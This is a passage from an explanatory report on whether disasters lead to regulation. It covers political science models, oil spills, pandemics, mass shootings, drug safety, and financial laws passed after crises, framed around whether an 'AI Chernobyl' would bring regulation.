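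*Nuclear Power in America after Three Mile Island*, written two weeks after the 1979 accident, said that the industry's future had already been in doubt, mainly for economic reasons, including slower growth in electricity demand. This economic explanation overlaps with the political ones, though. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, the economist Linda Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had greatly affected licensing and costs. She blamed the regulators' inability to decide how much risk was acceptable.

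If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the effect of an accident depends on whether the monopoly is already weak. That would help explain why Three Mile Island changed so much more than the 1966 accident near Detroit, in which fuel melted, although Three Mile Island was also far more serious.

### Why budgets have fat tails

Case studies of collapsed monopolies have the same selection problem as a list of laws. Jones and Baumgartner later looked for the same pattern in the whole federal budget.

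If officials adjusted spending in proportion to many small, independent pressures, most yearly changes would be moderate and would form a bell curve. If officials instead ignored most problems and occasionally overreacted to one, more changes would be tiny and more would be huge. In the invented example below, two governments each make 1,000 yearly changes to their programmes. For both, the average change is zero and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 percentage points.

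| Size of yearly change, up or down (invented numbers) | Government A: steady adjustment | Government B: neglect and lurches |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 per cent | 383 | 692 |
| 5 to 30 per cent | 614 | 285 |
| More than 30 per cent | 3 | 23 |

Government A's changes follow a single bell curve. In Government B, 95 per cent of the changes come from a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and 5 per cent come from a wide one with a standard deviation of 40. A graph of B's changes therefore has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a graph of A's, even though the two have the same average and overall spread.

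The real budget looks like Government B's. Jones and Baumgartner examined about 3,300 yearly budget changes between 1947 and 2003. A bell curve would have produced some 15 to 20 extreme values, according to Cairney, but they found 75 increases of more than 160 per cent. Researchers have since found the same basic shape in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark.

This is good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but it doesn't show what caused them. A budget can triple because of a war or because a government decided to expand a tiny programme. The pattern is also more extreme for budgets than for early steps in the policy process, such as committee hearings, because a committee can take up a new subject more easily than a government can move money. So after a disaster, hearings should be much more common than costly new programmes.

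### Why a shock needs a coalition

Paul Sabatier, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, thought researchers should follow a policy for at least a decade. In a model he published in 1988 and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, officials, lobbyists, scientists and journalists who share basic beliefs about a policy field work together for years in *advocacy coalitions*. One coalition usually dominates, and evidence alone rarely persuades its members to abandon those beliefs.

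In their 1993 version, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith proposed that major change requires a shock from outside the policy field. That shock could be a disaster, but it could also be a change of government or, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, a shift in public opinion or a recession, so the proposal gives only limited support to the view that regulation needs a disaster. They later added routes to major change that need no outside shock, such as a negotiated agreement between coalitions.

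They also held that a shock alone is not enough to change policy. After an accident, the dominant coalition can blame a careless operator and offer more training, while its rivals call for new rules. The rivals will succeed only if they have the money, allies and access to exploit the event. If no rivals have organised, the dominant coalition may be left to investigate itself.

### The Exxon Valdez in each model

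On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act less than seventeen months later. The act raised shipowners' liability, required double hulls on new tankers and made companies plan for large spills.

Congress had been trying to pass a comprehensive oil spill law for about fourteen years. The main obstacle was a dispute over whether federal liability limits should override stricter state laws. The House tended to favor overriding them, but senators from coastal states, notably George Mitchell of Maine, were opposed.

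In Downs's terms, the spill was a clear case of alarmed discovery. Birkland thinks the setting made it especially shocking, because television viewers could watch oil spread over what they thought of as pristine wilderness. He suggests that broadcasters would have struggled to get such pictures out twenty years earlier. Congress acted before interest faded, perhaps because oil and shipping companies bore most of the cost and voters hardly noticed it.

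The garbage can model helps to explain the contents of the act, many of which were older than the spill. American officials had pressed for double bottoms on tankers in the 1970s. Congress had created a trust fund in 1986 to pay for cleaning up spills, but it didn't authorise anyone to collect or spend the money until the 1990 act.

Kingdon's model accounts for the timing. Representative Walter Jones had introduced the House bill about a week before the spill, so a proposal was ready. Mitchell had become Senate majority leader in January, so the politics had shifted too. The spill added urgency. But the new Congress might have passed some version of the bill anyway, so the spill may have sped up the law without being necessary for it.

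Punctuated equilibrium fits less well, because Congress had argued openly about liability for years and the two sides had blocked each other. No small group had been settling the matter in private. The theory does fit the abrupt end of the long stalemate and the new image of oil transport that replaced the old one.

Sabatier's model describes that stalemate better. A coalition of oil and shipping companies wanted one national limit on their liability, while a coalition of environmental groups and coastal states wanted to keep stricter state laws. The spill strengthened the second coalition, which was already organised, and the act left states free to impose higher liability.

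An earlier spill tests these explanations. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and lost more than 7 million gallons of oil. Congress tightened some rules for tankers in 1978 but did not resolve the dispute over liability. A political scientist can easily explain this, since the wind blew most of the oil out to sea and there were no ruined beaches to show on television. But if Congress had passed the full law in 1977, the same political scientist could have explained that too, by pointing to the New England fishing industry and a newly elected president.

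### Can the models predict anything?

Most critics make this complaint about Kingdon's model in particular. Its three streams must have come together whenever a law passes, so finding that they did proves little unless somebody measured them beforehand. Cairney and Jones argue that the model became popular partly because researchers can read one book and write a publishable case study without testing a hypothesis. Another team counted 311 studies that applied the model between 2000 and 2014. Even among 41 studies that a leading scholar of the model had picked, Cairney and Jones found only a few that engaged seriously with wider theory.

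*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution review (Signé 2026), describes one fix that Nicole Herweg and colleagues proposed in 2015, which was to split Kingdon's window in two. In the *agenda window*, entrepreneurs attach a solution to a problem and produce a worked-out proposal. In the *decision window*, politicians bargain over whether to adopt it, and party majorities and veto powers matter much more. In 2024, Camilla Bakken Øvald added that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to act, which leaves the policy's contents open to further argument.

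Separating the agenda window from the decision window makes it easier to see where a disaster's influence ends. The Grand Canyon collision opened an agenda window for a permanent aviation agency, but the decision window opened only after two more collisions. A researcher looking for a single window would have to classify the first collision as a success or a failure, even though it had put the agency on the agenda without yet producing a decision.

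Cairney and Zahariadis tried to make the model testable with five propositions, which Signé summarises:

- Officials come to see an issue as a problem after a sudden change in an indicator, evidence that an existing policy has failed, or a focusing event.
- A proposal does better if it is technically workable, fits prevailing values and has an acceptable cost.
- Politicians are more receptive if the governing party is associated with the issue, the national mood is favourable and organised opposition is weak.
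- Entrepreneurs succeed through persistence, access to powerful people and skill at building coalitions.
- An issue is most likely to reach the agenda when a skilled entrepreneur joins the streams while a window is open.

A researcher could score a set of bills on the second and third propositions before a disaster, then see which advanced afterward. The fourth and fifth are harder to test fairly, because researchers may be tempted to call an entrepreneur skilled only after the bill has passed. Cairney and Zahariadis consider major policy change hard to predict even when the conditions for it can be measured.

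Researchers have since kept extending the model. Signé's review covers versions that add streams for the stages of decision-making, existing programmes, social media and public opinion, and technology. These additions describe modern politics more fully, but each also gives researchers another way to explain why a prediction failed.

Khanal and colleagues revised this account in 2025, arguing that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" that can influence which problems officials notice, which solutions they consider and which politicians listen. These companies do not need to wait for a policy window, and when a disaster opens one, they may be as well prepared as the people who want to regulate them. Signé advises people who want action on a neglected problem to build their organisations and agree on a clear account of the problem before a crisis comes.

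## Measuring whether disasters change policy, 1997 to 2026

To find out whether a disaster is sufficient for regulation, researchers have to start with disasters, including those that led to no regulation. Thomas Birkland did this for four kinds of disaster in his 1997 book *After Disaster* and a 1998 article. Other researchers have since counted gun laws after mass shootings, safety policies after floods and earthquakes, and climate laws after storms.

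### What makes an event "focusing"

Each part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event has a political reason behind it. The event must be *sudden*, so that the people responsible have no time to prepare an explanation. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that suddenness can also help officials by letting them claim that nobody could have foreseen the event and blame chance instead of human error.

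The event must be *relatively rare*, because people get used to frequent harms. Car crashes kill far more people than plane crashes, but they happen every day, and few make the national news.

A focusing event must be harmful or reveal the possibility of greater harm. This criterion includes near misses such as Three Mile Island, where the danger was more important than the injuries.

The harm must fall on *a particular place or group*. Victims who live in the same town or do the same job can find one another and organise, and reporters know where to go.

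Finally, the public and policymakers must learn of the event *at about the same time*. A company that discovers a fault months before anyone else can decide how to explain it, brief friendly officials and perhaps fix it quietly. It has no such head start when an explosion is shown on live television.

### What witnesses told Congress

Birkland measured the agenda through testimony at congressional hearings on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For each witness, he coded the main topic, the tone, and whether the testimony discussed a specific event. If disasters drive the agenda, witnesses should spend much of their time on them and be more critical when discussing them.

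Oil spills fit this prediction best. Birkland found that witnesses testifying about oil were more likely than those testifying about nuclear power to discuss a particular event, and that the oil witnesses were more critical after a spill than at other times.

The gap between oil and nuclear power may exist partly because the United States had many large oil spills in the decades before Birkland's study but only one famous reactor accident. Committee chairs also choose most of the witnesses, so a harsher hearing may mean that the chair wanted to hear from critics. That would still be a change in the agenda, but it would be weaker evidence of what the witnesses' organisations were doing. Critical testimony also does not by itself change any rules.

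### Why earthquakes and hurricanes led to different discussions

One of the two causes Birkland proposed for the differences between fields is how visible the harm is. When oil washed up on Alaska's beaches, the industry's supporters could say little except that they would clean it up. At Three Mile Island, the damage was inside a sealed building and the health effects were too small to detect, so supporters of nuclear power could argue that the safety systems had worked, while opponents argued that the public had been lucky.

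The other cause is whether an organised coalition is ready to use the event. Earthquakes and hurricanes both wreck buildings in plain view, so visibility can't explain why Congress discussed them differently. A community of seismologists and engineers had worked for years to prevent earthquake damage, with support from a federal programme that Congress created in 1977. After an earthquake, these experts could tell a committee which buildings had failed and what a better building code would require. No comparable group pressed for preventing hurricane damage, and hearings after hurricanes tended to focus on relief for victims.

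However, an organised coalition helps only if its opponents are weaker. Committed groups both supported and opposed nuclear power, and each side had an interpretation ready for any accident.

### COVID-19 as a test of the definition

DeLeo, Birkland and their colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, partly because officials knew about it before the public did. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, three weeks before the first American case. US health agencies were already preparing in the first week of January, when the New York Times ran its first story, but most Americans paid little attention until February or March.

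The pandemic took over the agenda anyway. The researchers counted how often Congress and the New York Times mentioned new diseases in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They estimated that each additional 1.7 million COVID cases was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the Congressional Record and more than 300 per cent more newspaper stories. The figures are rough because they are based on only nine months of the pandemic.

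Other outbreaks had much less consistent effects. Bird flu raised attention in Congress even though it infected very few people. The 2014 Ebola epidemic increased newspaper coverage but had no statistically significant effect on attention in Congress, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic had no significant effect on either. But earlier research credited Ebola with substantial policy change, so counting mentions may miss some of what legislators do.

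By the middle of August 2020, Congress had passed eleven laws in response to COVID, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for testing, unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses, among other things, but none of them reformed public health institutions to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues expected such reforms once the crisis eased, and in December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. A count of laws passed in the first six months would have shown an enormous response, but nearly all of it was emergency aid.

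The researchers concluded that indicators and focusing events are not separate categories. If cases of a disease mount quickly enough, people start to treat the statistics as one event. A slow threat can also give officials a better chance to prepare than a sudden one. SARS spread quickly in 2003 but faded within months, which left officials little time to learn from it. Bird flu lingered for years with few cases, and US policymakers used the time to revise vaccine liability laws before any pandemic arrived.

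### Gun laws after mass shootings

The best evidence on whether attention turns into law comes from gun policy, on which Americans are bitterly divided. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected the gun bills introduced in all fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014. They found 20,409 bills and 3,199 enacted laws. They defined a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the killer, and excluded gang violence and other crime.

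They then compared a state's gun legislation before and after a mass shooting, using the other states to control for national trends. Nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting, and a state's economic and political conditions barely helped to predict one. A difference in legislation that appears after a shooting is therefore probably an effect of the shooting.

A mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills in the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 per cent of gun deaths, but each death in one had as much effect on the number of bills as roughly 125 ordinary gun murders. The figure of 125 is imprecise, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The effect also grew with television coverage, and each extra hour of gun-related stories on the national evening news was associated with 13 per cent more bills.

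The results for laws were different, and they depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislatures | Democratic legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48 per cent | Up 11 per cent (not significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32 per cent | Up 7 per cent (not significant) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | Up 115 per cent | Down (not significant) |
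| Laws tightening restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

Republican legislatures more than doubled the number of laws that made guns easier to own or carry. Their members saw these laws as a response to the shootings. After the murders at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in 2018, Florida passed a law that let more teachers carry guns, and a Republican representative argued that it would allow "the good guys to stop the bad". But Florida had also raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 within a month of the shooting, so the same event contributed to both looser and stricter gun laws.

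Luca and colleagues suggest that organisation may be part of the explanation. During the period they studied, supporters of gun rights were more likely to write to politicians and give money, and gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Supporters of stricter laws have since organised. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that after future shootings they would be "well-informed and ready to promote specific policies", unlike their predecessors.

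The study can't show that bills introduced after a shooting are mostly symbolic. About 16 per cent of all gun bills became law. If the extra bills had passed at the same rate, the number of laws would also have risen by about 15 per cent. The estimate for all legislatures together was 9 per cent, but it is so uncertain that the true increase could be zero or more than 15 per cent. The lack of a significant effect on stricter laws is similarly inconclusive.

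The results on direction have another weakness. The researchers paid people to read a summary of each law and decide whether it loosened or tightened restrictions, but two readers of the same summary agreed only 52 per cent of the time. Dropping the disputed and neutral laws left just 37 per cent of the total. The method also can't detect a national response, because it compares states with one another. If the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut had changed the law equally in every state, the method would have shown no effect.

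### The drug deaths of 1937

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, discuss the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. They note that scholars have applied it to the Bhopal gas leak in India, but also to Ralph Nader's report on unsafe cars and to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about meat-packing. If a novel can count as the tragedy, scholars can find one behind nearly every law.

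Carpenter and Sin examined the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which seems to be a clear case of a disaster leading to regulation. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug that worked well against streptococcal infections, as a liquid that children could swallow. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing the mixture's safety. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 adults and 34 children died. The law at the time did not require companies to get approval before selling a new drug.

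But a bill to replace the old drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. Its sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, also led the inquiry into the air crash that killed Bronson Cutting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had assembled an exhibition of dangerous but legal products. A reporter called it the "American Chamber of Horrors", and Eleanor Roosevelt went to see it. *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (Food and Drug Law Institute, 2018) explains that a book based on the exhibition helped win over women's groups, which then defended the bill's consumer protections. By 1937 legislators had settled most of their disagreements but still had not passed the bill, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981).

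The deaths gave officials a reason to expand the bill as well as speed it up. The secretary of agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, sent Congress a report that presented the poisonings as avoidable and included a letter and photograph from the mother of a girl who had died. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, legislators redrafted the stalled bill based on the report, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it eight months after the first deaths. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

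The 1937 deaths therefore changed the contents of a law more than the Grand Canyon collision did. The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* says the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and propelled the bill through Congress. Ballentine makes the more modest claim that the deaths "hastened final enactment". Both may be right, because without the deaths Congress might still have passed a general food and drug law in 1939 or 1940, but one that didn't require safety tests.

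The public outcry is the weakest part of the story. Five months after Roosevelt signed the act, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. If public anger had driven the final votes, the bill's most active supporters would probably have known it had passed. Legislators may have acted because they expected public anger if there was another poisoning, or because they found the secretary's report persuasive.

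### Countries and cities after natural disasters

The history of a single law can show how a disaster changed policy, but measuring how often this happens takes many cases, which natural hazards provide. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries that had reported on their progress under a United Nations plan to reduce losses from floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards. Governments rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as setting up early warning systems.

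The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–11 and 2011–15. They then checked whether scores had improved more in countries that had suffered more frequent or severe disasters in the earlier period than was usual for them. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but the hard-hit ones did no better than the rest. The relationship between disasters and progress was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers measured disasters by number of events, deaths, people affected or money lost. It stayed that way when they allowed for national income, the type of hazard and each country's starting score.

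This is strong evidence that governments don't routinely improve their policies after natural disasters, but weaker evidence about a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The database of hazards includes any event that killed ten people or affected a hundred, so most of its events were not focusing events for a whole country. Governments also scored their own work, and the researchers checked the scores in detail for only two countries.

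Such scores can miss policy changes. Japan reported no change in its disaster policy after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, yet in the same period it replaced its nuclear regulator and imposed tougher safety standards on its reactors. Chile, which like Japan suffered losses far above its average, reported the second-largest improvement of any country. Daniel Nohrstedt thinks such differences depend partly on the political crisis that follows the emergency, when people start to question how leaders performed, according to Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021).

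Local governments might respond more readily, because angry residents can reach them more easily. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Overall, disasters had only a limited effect on what cities did, and the number of deaths made hardly any difference. Larger economic losses led to more measures against the same type of hazard, but only in countries with stable governments and officials appointed on merit.

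Nearly half of the measures addressed a type of hazard that had recently struck the region. Cities with more frequent disasters also took fewer measures against other hazards. A city that has just flooded may build a flood barrier and neglect heatwaves, even if heatwaves are likely to kill more people.

### Can several disasters do what one cannot?

In *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, O'Donovan (2017) asked whether governments respond to accumulated experience rather than to one unusual event. She studied American states that adopted policies to buy out flood-prone land, and measured the floods each state had suffered over the previous ten years.

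DeLeo and colleagues cite her work for the view that single events tend not to open policy windows. Her own summary is more cautious. She writes that the findings support the classic idea of a focusing event as a trigger for change, and that the events of the previous three years together also seem to matter. She calls this second result exploratory. The study therefore gives a reason to look at runs of disasters, such as the midair collisions of the 1950s, but it doesn't show that one disaster is not enough to change policy.

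### When recovery competes with prevention

Disasters might make some policies less likely. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a model in which a climate disaster has two opposite effects. Voters overreact to the disaster and think another is more likely than they did before, so they place more value on cutting emissions. But the disaster also destroys part of the country's output, and the government needs money, staff and political attention to rebuild. If the second effect is larger, the government does less to prevent climate change even though voters are more worried about it.

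A more severe disaster increases both voter concern and the cost of rebuilding, so it does not necessarily lead to more prevention. It may lead to less, because the cost of rebuilding can keep growing after voter concern has leveled off.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with the eight major storms that hit western Europe in 1990. Finland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had by far their most unusual year for disasters since 1980. Over the next decade these four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than twelve of their neighbours. Meanwhile, concern about global warming tended to rise most where the storms did the most economic damage.

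The researchers call this an illustration rather than a test, and four countries are too few to support much more. None of the sixteen had passed a climate law in the 1980s, so the two groups' records before the storms were bound to look alike and are little help in judging which countries would have legislated faster without the storms.

The argument also applies best to policies that need public money. A rule that makes a chemical company test its products costs the government much less than a sea wall or a new power grid. Such a rule would still have to compete for officials' time, as most congressional business did during the first months of COVID.

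### Is a disaster enough?

These studies are often hard to compare. There is broad support for the claim that disasters change the law much less reliably than they raise attention. There isn't broad support for the claims that disasters reliably raise attention or that the direction of legal change depends on who governs.

The public usually pays more attention to a problem after a disaster. Studies that Galanis and colleagues review found more concern about climate change after disasters in the United States, and after floods in Germany and Britain. Politicians respond less predictably. One study in the review found that unusual local weather made members of Congress more likely to vote for environmental measures. But a 2024 study of European parties by Wappenhans and colleagues found that Green parties briefly talked more about the environment after extreme weather, while mainstream parties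 did not. An accident can therefore alarm voters without leading lawmakers to take up the issue.

Studies of mass shootings, natural hazards and storms consistently find that a disaster does not guarantee a law. But none of them measures the share of major industrial accidents that lead to binding rules on the industry responsible, which would best test the executive's prediction about AI. Legislators may find it easier to act against a negligent company than after a flood, because there is somebody to regulate. The sulfanilamide law is consistent with this, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often industrial accidents lead to binding rules.

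The claim about who governs rests mainly on American gun laws, where the two parties want opposite things. Even there, Republican and Democratic legislatures did not differ statistically significantly in the total number of laws they enacted after a shooting. Luca and colleagues also found that shootings with ten or more deaths were followed by *stricter* laws under both parties. That result comes from only eleven cases, each of them one state in one year. It could mean that sufficiently terrible events overcome partisan divisions, as people who expect an AI Chernobyl to bring regulation assume.

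## Finance and aviation since 1998: laws written after crises, and what became of them

A law passed after a disaster may be badly designed, or regulators may stop enforcing it once the public loses interest. Congress has rewritten the rules for finance and aviation several times since 1998, usually after a crisis, and some of those laws are now old enough to judge. Aviation also has a system for learning from mistakes that hurt nobody, which is an alternative to waiting for the next crash.

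### A hedge fund's collapse that led to less regulation

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and rich clients. It started 1998 with $4.8 billion of its own capital, and in August it held more than $125 billion in assets, so a fall of less than 4 per cent in their value was enough to wipe out that capital. Russia defaulted on its debts that month, investors around the world sold risky assets, and the fund lost most of its capital within weeks. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gathered the fund's creditors, and 14 banks put in $3.6 billion to take it over. Jim Leach, who chaired a later hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, called this "an extraordinary intervention" to protect the financial system.

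This was a near miss, and a proposal for new rules was already public. The fund had made many of its bets through derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond or a currency. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had asked the public whether her agency should oversee derivatives that traders arranged privately instead of on an exchange. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected the same day. In October, weeks after the rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from writing such rules for six months.

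The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a panel of senior financial officials, then studied the collapse and concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the main problem was excessive borrowing. The group wanted hedge funds to disclose more, and it asked Congress to let the SEC and the CFTC collect information from brokers' unregulated affiliates, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). But it advised against regulating the funds directly for fear that this "could drive them offshore", according to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*. Eleven months later, the Treasury was still discussing the recommendations with Congress (U.S. Treasury, 2000).

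Congress never passed the hedge fund rules. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most privately traded derivatives from oversight by either agency. The face value of these contracts grew from about $95 trillion that month to more than $670 trillion by mid-2008. The insurer AIG, one of the biggest sellers, had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to pay. The US government eventually committed $182 billion to rescue it.

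The 1998 rescue worked so well that few people outside finance lost anything, so each side could draw its own lesson, as with Three Mile Island. Born's supporters could point to how close the system had come to disaster, while her opponents could reply that private banks had paid for the rescue. Her opponents also had a bill that banks wanted because they feared courts might refuse to enforce contracts whose legal status was unclear.

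The collapse had one lasting international effect. According to the Financial Stability Board, it was one of two episodes that led the Board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, to study heavily indebted funds. The Forum was then a new group of regulators from the main economies, and the Board replaced it in 2009.

### Enron, then WorldCom

Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden its debts in off-the-books partnerships, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. In April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild bill from Michael Oxley, a Republican. Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat, wanted a tougher bill with a strong, independent regulator for auditors. Accounting firms lobbied hard against it, and in May he postponed a committee vote because he lacked support.

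On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. President George W. Bush signed a similar final version on 30 July, thirty-five days after WorldCom's announcement.

The Senate committee approved Sarbanes's bill by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June, a week before WorldCom's admission, so the bill was already moving again. This complicates the usual account, in which Enron put reform on the agenda and WorldCom forced it through. WorldCom probably mattered most in the negotiations between the two chambers, when few House Republicans wanted to defend the weaker bill with an election four months away.

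The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts and could go to prison for lying. Companies also had to test their internal financial controls every year and pay an auditor to check the results. The SEC expected this last rule to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, but a survey of large companies found they spent an average of more than $4 million in the first year.

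Congress and the SEC have since narrowed the rule. The smallest companies never had to pay for the auditor's check, and Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012 it also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. Larger companies still have to comply.

### What governments required after 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the worst recession since the 1930s followed. Twenty-two months later, on 21 July 2010, President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. It required banks with more than $50 billion in assets to undergo annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates whether each bank could survive a severe recession. These banks also had to write plans for closing in an orderly way. A new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over policing mortgages and credit cards. The act brought most private derivatives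 under the SEC and the CFTC, and required traders to pass standard contracts through clearing houses, which collect deposits from both sides and pay out if one defaults.

Banking regulators from the main economies agreed on Basel III in 2010. It raised the minimum capital that banks must hold, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the old standard, a bank with $100 billion of assets, weighted by risk, needed as little as $2 billion of common equity. Basel III required $4.5 billion, plus a buffer of $2.5 billion that a bank could run down only by limiting its dividends and bonuses. Banks also had to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Each country must write the agreement into its own rules before it binds banks there.

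The Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in April 2009, coordinates this work but cannot compel its members to act. It publishes an annual list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy.

### The rollback, and the bank failures of 2023

Congress began weakening Dodd-Frank early. In December 2014 it used a spending bill to repeal most of a rule that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of insured banks. In May 2018, with the support of some Democrats, it raised the threshold for automatic strict supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply tougher rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed those rules as well.

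Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied Congress for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic in May.

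In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, and then its own supervisors, who had found problems but been slow to make the bank fix them. It also found that the looser rules had weakened supervision. Nobody can be sure the old rules would have saved the bank. The older liquidity requirement would probably have exposed a shortage of ready cash, but the main stress test in 2022 assumed interest rates would fall, so it would not have revealed the problem that caused the bank to fail.

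Regulators responded in July 2023 by proposing to complete Basel III with a large increase in capital requirements. The banks campaigned publicly against the plan. In March 2026 regulators withdrew it and proposed a new version, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new version would cut large banks' requirements by about 5 per cent, whereas an earlier one might have raised them by 20 per cent, according to 中财网 (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

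On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board also voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to ask for public comment on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) says the changes are meant to make the tests more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. They will also make the tests easier for banks to predict and reduce the effect of a bad result in any one year.

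### Romano's case against crisis laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has argued for two decades that a crisis is the worst time to write financial rules. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she writes that legislators act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they reach for "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly. She adds that the flaws get worse as markets change in ways nobody predicted, and that each crisis adds another layer of rules because the American system makes laws hard to repeal.

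Romano's first example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) reviews the research on independent directors, whom reformers had promoted for years, and reports that companies with more of them did not perform better. The act required audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, but none of the four studies that had looked for a link between such committees and company performance had found one. This finding is limited, because an audit committee's main job is to catch false accounts, which it can do without raising profits.

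Her remedy is to make crisis laws temporary. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) describes her proposal, under which both the statute and its regulations would expire on a set date and officials would have to review how they had worked. Congress would get a second chance to legislate after the panic had passed and the evidence had come in. She developed the idea with the ecologist Simon Levin in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021).

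### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues that banks are better placed to lobby than investors. Banks are few, rich and permanently organised, while investors number in the millions and each has too little at stake to follow a dispute over capital ratios. The Atlanta Fed gives the same explanation for why restrictive financial laws are rare and tend to follow scandals. In Coffee's account, a crisis briefly makes investors angry enough for a political entrepreneur to organise them, and reformers who wait for calmer times will get nothing.

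*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which strong legislation after a crisis is followed by half-hearted rules, "tepid enforcement" and eventually partial repeal, until the next crisis. Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one failure will bring down the whole financial system, are especially vulnerable to this weakening. Even investors may oppose them, since limits on risk can reduce lending and employment. An expiry date would therefore suit the banks, because the vote on renewal would come after public attention had faded.

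Coffee (2018) reported that the retreat from Dodd-Frank had been much faster than those after earlier crises. He suggested that stress testing may have been the act's most useful provision, and that Congress had predictably weakened it.

### Testing the two arguments

In 2014 Romano held that major financial laws were "invariably" the result of crises. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested a more careful version. She took 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010 from a government list, and three banking crises from economists' research: the Great Depression, the failure of many savings and loan associations in the 1980s, and the crisis of 2007–10. She counted the two years after each crisis as part of it. Her published estimates correspond to these counts of years:

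| 1927–2010 | Important banking law | No important banking law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
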